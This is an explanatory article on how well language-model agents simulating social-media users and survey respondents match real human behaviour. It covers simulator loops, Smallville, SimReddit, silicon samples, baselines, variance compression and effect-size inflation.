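# Simulating social-media users with language-model agents: how far they can stand in for real people

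## What a simulated social-media user is and how fidelity is measured

A simulated social-media user, or agent, is a program that stands in for a person on a social network or a working copy of one. It uses a large language model (LLM), which has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The program gives the model a description of a person and some posts, prompts it for that person's next action, and carries out that action. Researchers usually run dozens to thousands of agents together, so that one agent's posts appear in others' feeds. Simulation offers an alternative to trials on real users, which are slow and expensive, often need a platform's cooperation, and can have unintended bad effects. How much researchers can learn about real users from a simulation depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely simulated behaviour matches human behaviour.

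### One turn of a simulated user

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes an election simulator with 20,000 users. Each user has a profile drawn from US census data and a place in a real Twitter follower network.

The turn starts when the program writes a profile of the user into the model's input, including age, education, occupation, interests, and a political stance such as "moderate swing voter". This text is the persona, and giving a model information only through its input is called prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the behaviour the researcher wants to predict. A simulator faces a cold start when it must predict a user about whom the platform has recorded little or nothing.

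An LLM has no memory between calls, so the program adds a summary of the user's last session, including the posts the user reacted to. Some simulators keep a longer record and search it for entries relevant to the current posts, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) do in *MIDSim*.

Then the program assembles a feed of at most five posts. It discards posts that the user has already seen, unless they have new replies. From the rest it draws a mixture of posts on the user's interests, posts by followed authors, popular posts and a few for exploration, and it sorts these with followed authors at the top. Other simulators rank by formula. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, score each post as

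$$s = \operatorname{sign}(v)\,\log_{10}\max(|v|,1) + \frac{t-t_0}{800}$$

where $v$ is the post's net number of comments, $t$ its time of creation and $t_0$ a fixed starting point. Going from 10 comments to 100 lifts a post as much as being 800 time units newer. They then add random noise, so that the agents do not all read the same posts and pile onto them.

In the last step, the model chooses what the user does. In Shirani and Bayati's simulator, it must return "nothing", "like" or "reply" for each post in the feed, along with the text of any reply and a decision to follow or unfollow the post's author. It also returns the user's likelihood of voting, from 0 to 4, and the time of the next visit. A fixed share of the active users also write a new post. Many other simulators allow reposting too. The program records all this and moves on to the next users, whose feeds may now contain what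 the earlier user wrote.

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) reduces the loop to three functions: $u$ updates a user's state from incoming messages, $b$ turns that state into new messages, and $r$ filters and ranks messages before they reach a reader. This notation separates errors in modelling the users ($u$ and $b$) from errors in modelling the platform ($r$).

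The modeller sets some of the agents' apparent behaviour in this loop. Shirani and Bayati instruct their agents to use replies sparingly and to favour posts near the top of the feed. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) fixes the probability that a user is active at each step. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes prompts telling agents that humans "typically take a very limited number of actions". A simulation with such settings may well show a realistic amount of activity, but that amount results from the modeller's choices.

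### The older, rule-based agents

Social scientists simulated crowds long before LLMs existed. In their agent-based models each agent follows a rule that the modeller writes by hand. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, take as their example the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads. At each step an agent adopts the product if

$$x_1 < p \quad \text{or} \quad x_2 < q\,\frac{n_a}{n}$$

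where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, $n$ is the number of the agent's neighbours and $n_a$ the number of neighbours who have already adopted. The parameter $p$ stands for advertising and mass media, $q$ for word of mouth. That is the whole agent, and when the adoption curve changes shape the modeller can trace the change to $p$ or $q$.

Such an agent cannot read, though, so it treats two differently worded warning labels as identical until the modeller gives each one a number. An LLM agent responds to the wording, which is a large advantage on platforms full of text. But Zeng and colleagues think the LLM agent's behaviour is too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to serve as an explanation.

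LLM agents can predict how much a topic will be shared more accurately than a standard rule-based model. Liu and colleagues replayed one event, the reviewer leak at the AI conference ICLR, on Sina Weibo, RedNote and Twitter. Their LLM agents predicted the total volume of sharing with an average error of 2% to 7%, depending on platform and model. A standard rule-based model, in which posts travel along follower links with a set probability, was off by 62% on Twitter and 82% on RedNote. The comparison somewhat favors the LLMs, because the rule-based models ran on default settings and had no recommendation feed, while Liu and colleagues chose a separate exposure setting for Twitter.

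### What researchers want them for

Simulated users are most commonly used to test a change before real users see it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting people to engage with verified news, to choose the most promising for a human trial. *PolicySim* (2026) provides a similar simulated environment for testing platforms' own intervention policies.

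European law provides another reason to simulate users. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The assessment must cover recommender and moderation systems, according to CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, and the platform must then mitigate the risks it finds. Münker and colleagues point out that this calls for counterfactual evidence, such as whether a different ranking rule would have done less harm. They argue that simulation is the best way to get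 this evidence because nobody has to test the alternative on real users. The EU has funded a project called TWON, which builds "digital twins" of social networks to study how they would behave under another design, according to *A deeper understanding of online social platforms*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

Simulated users can also test a recommender on a real platform. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), LLM agents operate test accounts and decide for each tweet whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The agents are instructed to give at least one active response every five tweets, because an account that only scrolls gives the recommender little to learn from.

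The study of manipulation is the use most open to misuse. Shirani and Bayati's agents let researchers vary a get-out-the-vote message at will, and someone with worse intentions could refine a false message the same way.

### Four levels of fidelity

These uses require fidelity at different levels. At the individual level, researchers may want to know whether a simulated user makes the same choices as a particular person. At the population level, they may want to know whether simulated users split between options in the same proportions as real users. At the platform level, they compare simulated and real activity, including how much people post, how long threads run and how much a few accounts dominate. At the level of effects, they change something and check whether simulated behaviour shifts as much as human behaviour does. A simulation has operational validity when its outputs match real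 data well enough for the intended use. Believability, which is whether people find the behaviour plausible, is a weaker test that requires no real data.

Much of this research started at the population level. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-3 short first-person backstories of real participants in US surveys and had it complete a sentence about how each one voted. They call these simulated respondents a silicon sample, and they use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human subpopulations. Because internet text does not represent the electorate, they take the backstories $B$ from a representative survey and estimate the vote $V$ from $P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$, where only the first factor comes from the model. The estimated vote share for Mitt Romney in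 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey; for Donald Trump in 2020 it was 47.2%, against 41.2%. GPT-3's prediction matched the participant's own vote in 85% to 89% of cases. But the backstories included party and ideology, and among pure independents in 2020 agreement fell to 53%, close to chance. Argyle and colleagues explicitly do not claim to be able to simulate a specific individual.

It is still unclear whether newer models can accurately simulate even populations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03, which rose to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) finds that samples from GPT 5.4 still "diverge meaningfully" from human ones.

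### A hundred users and one post

Suppose a platform shows a post to 100 users. Seventy ignore it, 20 like it and 10 reply. A simulator that predicts "ignore" for everyone is right about 70 of them. This 70% is the modal baseline, the score for always predicting the most common answer. A simulator that scores below it predicts individuals less accurately than one that uses no information about them. But predicting "ignore" for everyone gets the platform's overall activity wrong, because it predicts no likes or replies.

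A second simulator assigns 70 ignores, 20 likes and 10 replies to the users at random. Its totals match the real population's exactly, but it predicts each person's action correctly only 54% of the time on average ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$), sixteen points worse than the simulator that always predicts "ignore". Matching the population and predicting individuals conflict because the safest guess about each person is their most likely action, and these guesses vary less than real actions do. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same conflict in published work, where a better match to the distribution can lower accuracy on single responses.

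People are not fully consistent either. If the platform could show the same 100 users the post afresh two weeks later, perhaps 80 would do what they did before. That 80% is the test-retest agreement, and researchers use it as a practical ceiling, often dividing a simulator's accuracy by it. Always-ignore then scores 70/80, or 87.5%, which sounds excellent. A score of this kind means little unless the modal baseline stands beside it. (Nor is the ceiling absolute. Someone who ignores eight such posts in ten and likes the other two will match her own earlier choice 68% of the time, while a constant guess of "ignore" is right 80% of the time.)

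If ignoring counts as 0 and any action as 1, the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ among the real users and zero among the always-ignore users. This is the extreme case of variance compression, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. Milder cases are common. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that in four public survey datasets, the median spread of LLM answers was 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99 times the human standard deviation.

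Suppose the platform then moves the post to the top of the feed, and 33 users act on it instead of 30. Neither simulator accounts for position, so both predict no change. A simulator that goes from 50 actions to 53 gets the population total wrong but the effect right, because the same error is in both runs and cancels out. One that goes from 30 to 45 starts with the right total but predicts five times the true effect, which is called effect-size inflation.

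### The same gaps in real data

Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a simulator's answers to a question among the participants leaves the average and spread unchanged but destroys every link between a person and an answer, so matching the average and spread is not evidence of matching individuals. They also tested the survey equivalent of the modal baseline, which predicts each person's answer as the average of everyone else's. It beat the LLM in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers raised its spread from 63% to 93% of the human figure, but the model then captured less of what was peculiar to each person's answer on each question (1.71% of the variance, down from 4.31%).

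A simulation can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how individuals behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a cooperation game with their neighbours in a network. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the humans. But the agents varied less than people did, even with the model that, out of nine, had come closest to the human average. On one of the networks, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 for agents and 0.170 for people. Liu and colleagues' replay also matched the volume of sharing almost exactly, but its comments were less varied than real ones, and in the RedNote thread they examined closely, the agents missed some of the opposing views.

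The number of comments a simulated post gets can also depend on which LLM wrote it, a factor with no counterpart among people. Roytburg and Ippolito put agents running on different models in one network and gave them personas from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. With four models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. The study has no human benchmark, but it gives a reason to doubt that personas drive engagement in simulations of people.

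Shirani and Bayati modelled their simulation on a Facebook experiment with 61 million users, in which a message naming friends who had voted raised turnout and a plain reminder had no detectable effect. In the simulation, the message naming friends also raised turnout more than the reminder did (5.6% against 1.2%), but the effects were larger than on Facebook. That may be accurate enough for choosing between two messages, but not for forecasting turnout.

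Ahn and colleagues found 52 papers that used simulated respondents empirically. Of these, 35 compared only averages with human data, 11 looked at the distribution, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of those six reported the score a simulator would get by giving every participant the average answer.

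## Social Simulacra and Smallville: believability as the first test

Researchers at Stanford and Google built two early communities of LLM agents, a forum with a thousand invented members (2022) and a small town in a video game (2023). They tested the believability of both by asking people to judge the output. The models they used, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but later researchers reused the designs and the test.

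### A forum filled before it opens

A designer can test a new online community with a dozen friends, but trolls and spammers tend to appear only once it has many more members. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) presents SimReddit, a tool that fills a planned subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) with simulated threads before anyone joins. The designer writes a goal, some rules and about ten personas, each just a name and a phrase such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 extends the list to 1,000 personas. The program prompts the model for a post by one of them, and after each comment the thread has a probability of about 0.65 of getting another reply. Designers can also insert a troll or a moderator into a thread, or regenerate it several times to see how else it might have gone.

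The prompt turns each rule into a description of the member, so a rule against trolling becomes a statement that this person shares comments that are "not trolling". Adding a rule makes the simulated posts milder, though some trolls still break it. The posts change largely because the model has been instructed to write that way. Real members can ignore a rule, so the change is poor evidence of how well the rule would work.

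To test believability, Park and colleagues took 50 subreddits created after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not repeat their threads from memory, and generated new threads from each community's goal and rules. Participants saw pairs of threads, one real and one generated, and had to pick the real one. They were wrong 41% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is small but unlikely to be chance. The 50 participants' error rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error of the average is only about 1.4 points. Without personas in the prompt, participants were wrong about a third of the time, and without the goal and rules, 21% of the time.

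Another group of participants judged threads that paid crowdworkers had written for the same subreddits, and were wrong only 32% of the time, so the crowdworkers' threads were easier to spot as fake than GPT-3's. The crowdworkers were outsiders imitating community members, and passing the test apparently depends more on fitting in with the subreddit than on being human. Participants also judged one thread at a time, which cannot show whether the simulated forum as a whole had the right share of arguments or trolls.

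In a second study, 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities used SimReddit to plan a new one, and all but one revised their design after reading the simulated threads. One participant tested a warning on a simulated troll and got three possible replies: an apology, a sneer at the community and a claim to be telling the truth. The participant decided to let the troll stay after the first reply, ban it permanently after the second and ban it temporarily after the third. The study ended before any of these communities had real members, so nobody knows whether the revised designs worked better.

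### Memory, reflection and planning

SimReddit's members have no past beyond the thread they are in. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gave each simulated person a history. It placed 25 characters in Smallville, a game town with houses, a café, shops and a college, and simulated two days of game time. Each character started from one paragraph about its job and relationships, and was run by a generative agent, an LLM agent with stored memories, reflection and planning.

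The memory stream is a log, in plain English, of what the character does and perceives. It soon grows too long for the model's input, so the program scores every entry against the current situation and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

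All three weights $\alpha$ are 1. The program multiplies the recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the entry, so an entry not retrieved for a day keeps $0.995^{24}$, or about 89%, of its recency score. For importance, the model rates each new entry from 1 (mundane) to 10 (poignant); it gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush on a date. For relevance, the program converts the entry and the current situation into vectors that represent their meaning and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

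Before adding the three numbers, the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across all entries. If someone mentions a party, the entry for this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.2. Yesterday's invitation might score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.7, so it ranks higher. Because of the rescaling, the entry retrieved longest ago always gets 0 for recency, even if its raw value has barely dropped.

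Retrieval alone produces shallow answers. When the researchers asked the agent playing Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, it named the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though the two hardly talked. The program addresses this with a step called reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program shows the model the latest 100 log entries and asks which three questions could be answered from them. It retrieves entries for each question, asks the model for general conclusions and the entries that support them, and stores the conclusions in the log, where later reflections can build on them. With reflections about Klaus's research in the log, the agent chose Maria, a fellow student who also did research.

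Planning keeps a character's day coherent. A model given only Klaus's description and the time of day will send him to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So the program first has the model sketch the day in five to eight parts, then split these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plan is also stored in the log. At each time step, the program gives the model a description of what is happening nearby and prompts it to choose whether the character should carry on or react. If the character reacts, the program rewrites the rest of the plan.

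### What the evaluators ranked

After the two days, the researchers interviewed the agents with 25 questions on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to sudden events and reflections. They asked the same questions of versions of the program that could not use parts of the log (ablations), and had a crowdworker answer in character for each agent after watching a replay of its life. One hundred participants then each watched an agent's replay, with its full log available, and ranked the five answers to each question by believability. The researchers converted the ranks into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess.

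| Who answered | TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the most reduced version. Park and colleagues report a gap of about eight standard deviations between the top and bottom scores. This gap is less striking than it sounds because the standard deviation here measures uncertainty about each score, which shrinks as more people vote, and not how much the evaluators disagreed. The crowdworkers are also a low standard for comparison. Park and colleagues wanted only basic competence from them, and had to replace four of the 25 sets of answers because they were incoherent or out of character.

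The full version still made mistakes. One agent reported that it had not followed the local election, although its log contained a conversation about a candidate. Another was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party but sure of what it had to discuss there. A third described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Agents walked into closed shops and an occupied one-person bathroom, and as they learned of more places, some began going to the bar for lunch. They were also too formal and too agreeable. Isabella, the party's host, rarely turned down a suggestion, even for a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and over time she took on the other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training that makes models follow instructions. Agreeableness is probably the most serious of the recorded errors for a simulated social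 network, because users who seldom refuse or object cannot produce a realistic argument.

The party was the best-known result. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold it, and by the end 13 of the 25 agents knew about it. Of the 12 she had invited, five came. News of a candidate for mayor spread from one agent to eight, and the share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The researchers checked the logs to confirm that agents had heard the news they reported. But they had no human town to compare with, so nobody can tell whether 13 is too many, or whether three-quarters of the pairs in a real town would get to know each other in two days.

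The interviews have the same limitation. Klaus does not exist, so his answers could match only his own log and the evaluators' sense of how people talk. The ablations show that memory, planning and reflection each make answers more believable, which is useful to anyone building such agents. They do not show that the answers come any closer to those of a real person, and the two could even pull apart: real people forget parties and contradict themselves, and an evaluator with the complete log at hand may well mark that down. (Park later led a study that built agents from interviews with real people, whose own answers then served as the standard.)

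### Validation in later simulations

Smallville inspired a wave of similar simulations, many with more ambitious purposes than a game. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour, including both of Park's. They asked whether each study had shown operational validity, which required evidence that was relevant to the study's purpose, came from human data and held up over several runs.

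Fifteen of the 35 studies offered only subjective evidence, and 22 relied mainly on it. About half made some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. The most common main method, used in 14 studies, was to show that the simulation had produced a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. But LLMs are trained on research about echo chambers and may be reproducing it. Twelve studies relied mainly on judges. Some judges were LLMs, which makes the test circular. Untrained people are not much better, since they struggle to tell machine text from human text.

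Another 12 studies checked their simulations mainly against human data, but often compared the wrong thing. Matching the style of users' posts does little to show that a simulation captures how a feed algorithm affects them. Larooij and Törnberg would want evidence that agents share posts, form ties or respond to exposure as people do.

Most of the studies also reported a single run, although the same prompt can produce different output each time. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg work through an example with 100 agents, each interacting ten times per step for 100 steps. One run costs about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025, and a modest test of two settings takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000. With the larger GPT-4.1 a run costs $100. (They put the full test at half a million dollars, but their own figures multiply to $100,000.)

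Later work suggests that a single configuration can be as misleading as a single run. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a repeated cooperation game and changed only the layout of the persona, for example from a paragraph to a table. Cooperation moved by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, while the same change moved it by one point with another model. Evaluators who read a few transcripts from either version could not notice the problem.

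The review is limited because a single person classified the studies and because it left out simulations whose agents do not interact, such as Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples and the agents built from interviews. Researchers can most easily check a simulated person against a real one in those excluded simulations, so the verdict applies to simulated societies and not to every use of simulated people.

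Practice has changed slowly since then. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, looked at 21 studies and found that most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked whether agents varied as much as people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for still offering a few hand-picked transcripts as evidence of realism. The literature has also grown much larger, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from the first three months of 2026.

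### Where believability is enough

A prototype can be useful without being accurate. Designers learn from paper sketches of a screen, and sometimes from a block of wood standing in for a handheld device. In *Social Simulacra*, Park and colleagues claim only this kind of usefulness for their simulated forum, which they say "will not predict the future". A designer who reads a simulated troll's post needs to know only that somebody might write something like it, because if nobody ever does, the only harm is an unnecessary rule.

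Critics of the method largely accept this. Larooij and Törnberg think these simulations may be most useful for rapid prototyping and early-stage theorising. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, class believability rankings as "heuristic" validation, which can support exploration but cannot confirm a hypothesis. They describe a sensible order of work in which researchers simulate first, use the results to choose which design to test, and then test it on people. Ye and colleagues ask for only modest checks when a simulation is used to generate ideas, though even then the result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

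Even as a prototype, a believable forum can mislead by leaving problems out. Park and colleagues warn that a designer who has dealt with every problem in the simulated threads may conclude that there are no others. Believability is also not enough to tell a designer which of two rules would reduce trolling more, because that depends on the size of each rule's effect. One of the 16 designers doubted that the tool could predict what would happen "when I change this or that rule, just because humans are so unpredictable".

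## Simulations of 1,052 interviewed people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated real people rather than invented characters like Smallville's. They interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, had a language model answer survey questions as each participant, and compared its answers with the participant's own. The 2024 version used GPT-4o. For a 2026 revision, the researchers reran everything on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic.

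### The interviews and the held-out questions

An AI conducted the interviews by voice, using a shortened script from the American Voices Project, a Stanford study of American lives. The script opens by asking for the participant's life story and goes on to family, work, the police, politics, health, religion and money. Park and colleagues chose a script by outside researchers so that they could not tailor the questions to the test that followed. Each of the 99 scripted questions had a time limit, from a few seconds to about ten minutes for the life story. After each reply, GPT-4o either moved on or asked a follow-up, based on the latest part of the conversation and a running list of notes on the participant, much like the reflections in Smallville. Interviews averaged about 82 follow-up questions, and participants spoke an average of 6,491 words.

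Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could calculate test-retest consistency for every measure. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first round, 1,052 finished both. They came from an online panel with demographic quotas, but 35% were Democrats (the target was 27%) and only 2% had not finished high school (the target was 11%).

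The researchers simulated each participant five times and changed only what the model could read about the person:

- **Demographics:** age, gender, race, political ideology and party.
- **Persona:** a short paragraph in which participants described themselves as they might to a stranger.
- **Survey:** the participant's answers to other GSS questions and the personality questionnaire.
- **Interview:** the full transcript.
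- **Combined:** the transcript and the survey answers.

The researchers never gave the model the answer it had to predict. For personality, they withheld every question on the trait being predicted. They also compared all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions and dropped 27 GSS questions that appeared in the interview in nearly the same words, such as whether the person was born in the United States. This left 150 GSS questions.

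Some of the remaining questions were still easy. The answer is explicit in the transcript for about one in ten of them and implied for another three in ten. One participant, for example, had been on disability benefits for 17 years and so presumably had no supervisor at work. The survey input also still included answers to questions closely related to the one being predicted. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, its input could include the same person's view of sex between teenagers.

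### What the accuracy figures mean

The table shows how often each method picked the participant's exact answer. The last two columns give accuracy divided by the retest figure, and the share of the gap between the modal baseline and the retest figure that each method closes.

| Method | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone (modal baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
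| Persona | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Combined | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, combined input | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later (retest) | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

For demographics and for the combined input, the two calculations are:

$$\frac{60.4}{79.5} \approx 76\% \qquad \frac{60.4-59.3}{79.5-59.3} = \frac{1.1}{20.2} \approx 5\%$$

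$$\frac{72.8}{79.5} \approx 92\% \qquad \frac{72.8-59.3}{79.5-59.3} = \frac{13.5}{20.2} \approx 67\%$$

Dividing by the retest figure makes the demographic simulation look better at predicting individuals than it is, since the modal baseline, which guesses the same answers for everyone, already scores 75%. A fairer test of individual prediction is how much of the gap between the baseline and the retest figure a simulation closes, because this excludes accuracy that comes from knowing what Americans in general say. Of the 150 questions, the baseline gets about 89 right, the demographic simulation 91, the combined simulation 109, and the participants themselves 119 when asked again.

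The baseline is slightly high because it uses the most common answers in this sample, which a simulator would not know in advance. The most common answers in the public 2022 GSS score 56.3% on the 132 questions that both surveys share. From that starting point, demographics would still cover only about 18% of the gap, and the combined input 71%.

The 2024 version reported that simulations built from interviews were 85% as accurate as the participants' own retest. Newer papers still quote this number, including *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026). It is the accuracy of the GPT-4o simulations divided by the participants' two-week agreement, the same kind of ratio as the 76% and 92% above. On the 150 questions that remain after the screening, GPT-4o scores 83%.

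The interview simulation's scores on five personality traits correlate at 0.83 with the participant's own. But this figure compares the five traits within one person, so a simulator can score well by reproducing the general tendency of people to rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. The average correlation across people, which measures how well the simulation distinguishes, for example, more extraverted participants from less extraverted ones, is 0.56, compared with 0.86 on the retest.

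### Why more information helped

A self-written paragraph helped no more than a few demographic facts. This is a problem for the many simulators of social-media users that start from such a profile. Long, specific material raised scores more than a better model did. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 added about four points to each version, while moving from demographics to the combined input added twelve. GPT-4o with the combined input (68.3%) scored well above Opus 5.5 with demographics.

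The transcripts do not need to be very long, however. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each one, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of interview kept three-quarters of the advantage over demographics. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews scored 68.7%, which suggests that the model relies much more on what people say about their lives than on how they say it. Part of the advantage comes from retrieval, since the interview version does best where the transcript contains the answer. On questions whose answers the transcript neither states nor implies, its lead over demographics shrinks to about five points.

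The fine-tuned model in the table is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that the researchers trained on some participants' answers and tested on others. Training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% with the combined input. With demographics alone, the trained model reached only 62.2%, so training did not make up for knowing little about the person. It also requires real answers to the exact questions of interest. Decision trees, a much simpler method, reached 72.6% after learning from about 840 other participants' answers to each question. The combined simulation matched them without seeing any such answers, which is its main practical attraction: it can answer a question that nobody has yet put to a sample of people. (General and fine-tuned models also differ when the task is to predict people's posts.)

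### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also checked the simulated population as a whole for eight distortions that earlier research had reported, and measured each one. They then calculated the share of the gap between the demographic simulation and the real participants that the combined input closed for each distortion.

| Distortion | Demographics | Combined | Real people | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
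| Biased averages (in human standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong distribution of answers (in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too strongly correlated with one another | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Attitudes collapsing onto one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
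| Effect-size inflation | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The third row uses the "earth mover's distance", which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that simulated answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. The fifth row gives the share of all variation in the answers explained by a single underlying dimension.

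Ideological sorting, the average strength of the correlation between a person's attitudes and their place on the liberal-conservative scale, matters most for simulated social networks. A conservative simulated from demographics tends to hold the conservative view on everything, whereas real conservatives are much less predictable. A researcher who studies polarization on a platform of such simulated users therefore starts with a population that is already too polarized. The combined input weakens the correlation, but it is still almost 50% stronger than among real people.

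The combined input narrowed the eight gaps by a median of 53.5% and fully closed none. Fine-tuning on the same material narrowed them by a median of 69%, and fine-tuning on demographics narrowed them by 28%. A score can also be closer to the human value just because the answers are noisier. This was the only reason the persona simulation had the weakest correlations between answers, and it was the least accurate of the five simulations about individuals.

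### Planning an experiment from simulated effects

The effect-size inflation figures come from the five experiments, which both participants and their simulations took part in. Effect size here is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread within them. With the combined input, the simulated effects were a median of 4.9 times too large.

Researchers often use an expected effect to decide how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

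$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. Because $d$ is squared, an effect that looks 4.9 times too large gives a sample $4.9^2 \approx 24$ times too small.

In one experiment, participants imagined being a typist who either badly needed a client or hardly needed one, and decided whether to offer a free sample. The effect among participants was $d = 0.33$, which takes 145 people per condition to detect reliably. The combined simulation produced $d = 1.62$, which would take only eight. (The formula gives six, but its results are slightly too low for very small samples.) A real experiment with eight people per condition would detect the effect only about one time in ten, and the researchers would probably conclude that there was no effect.

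Variance compression explains some of the inflation, because dividing by a smaller spread makes $d$ larger. But Park and colleagues attribute only about 37% of the inflation to the smaller spread, and the rest to simulated differences between conditions that were too large. In one extreme case, the demographic simulation of the typist experiment, all 513 simulated people in one condition chose the option of interest, compared with one of 539 in the other, giving an effect of $d = 32$.

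Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. In another experiment, a dehumanizing description of a stranger made no detectable difference to participants' willingness to harm him for money. The demographic simulation produced a significant effect, and the survey simulation produced one in the opposite direction. Only the two versions with interviews matched the participants in showing no detectable effect.

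The simulated effects were still in roughly the right order. Their correlation with the real effects was 0.92 for the combined input, though with only five experiments the plausible range is 0.22 to 0.99. Simulations may therefore be reasonable for choosing the most promising of several treatments, as they were for the two voting messages in Shirani and Bayati's simulation. Dividing every simulated effect by 4.9 would not give reliable sizes, because the inflation ranged from twofold to sevenfold in the four experiments with a clear human effect, so researchers need some real participants to correct the estimates.

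### What people say and what they do

The economic games came closest to observing behaviour, because participants could earn up to $10 depending on their choices. In the dictator game, a player decides how to split $5 with a stranger, who has no say. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $2 and the other gets $8. Defecting therefore pays $2 more whatever the other player does, yet many people cooperate. The other games were a trust game, in which participants played both roles, and a game about paying into a common pot.

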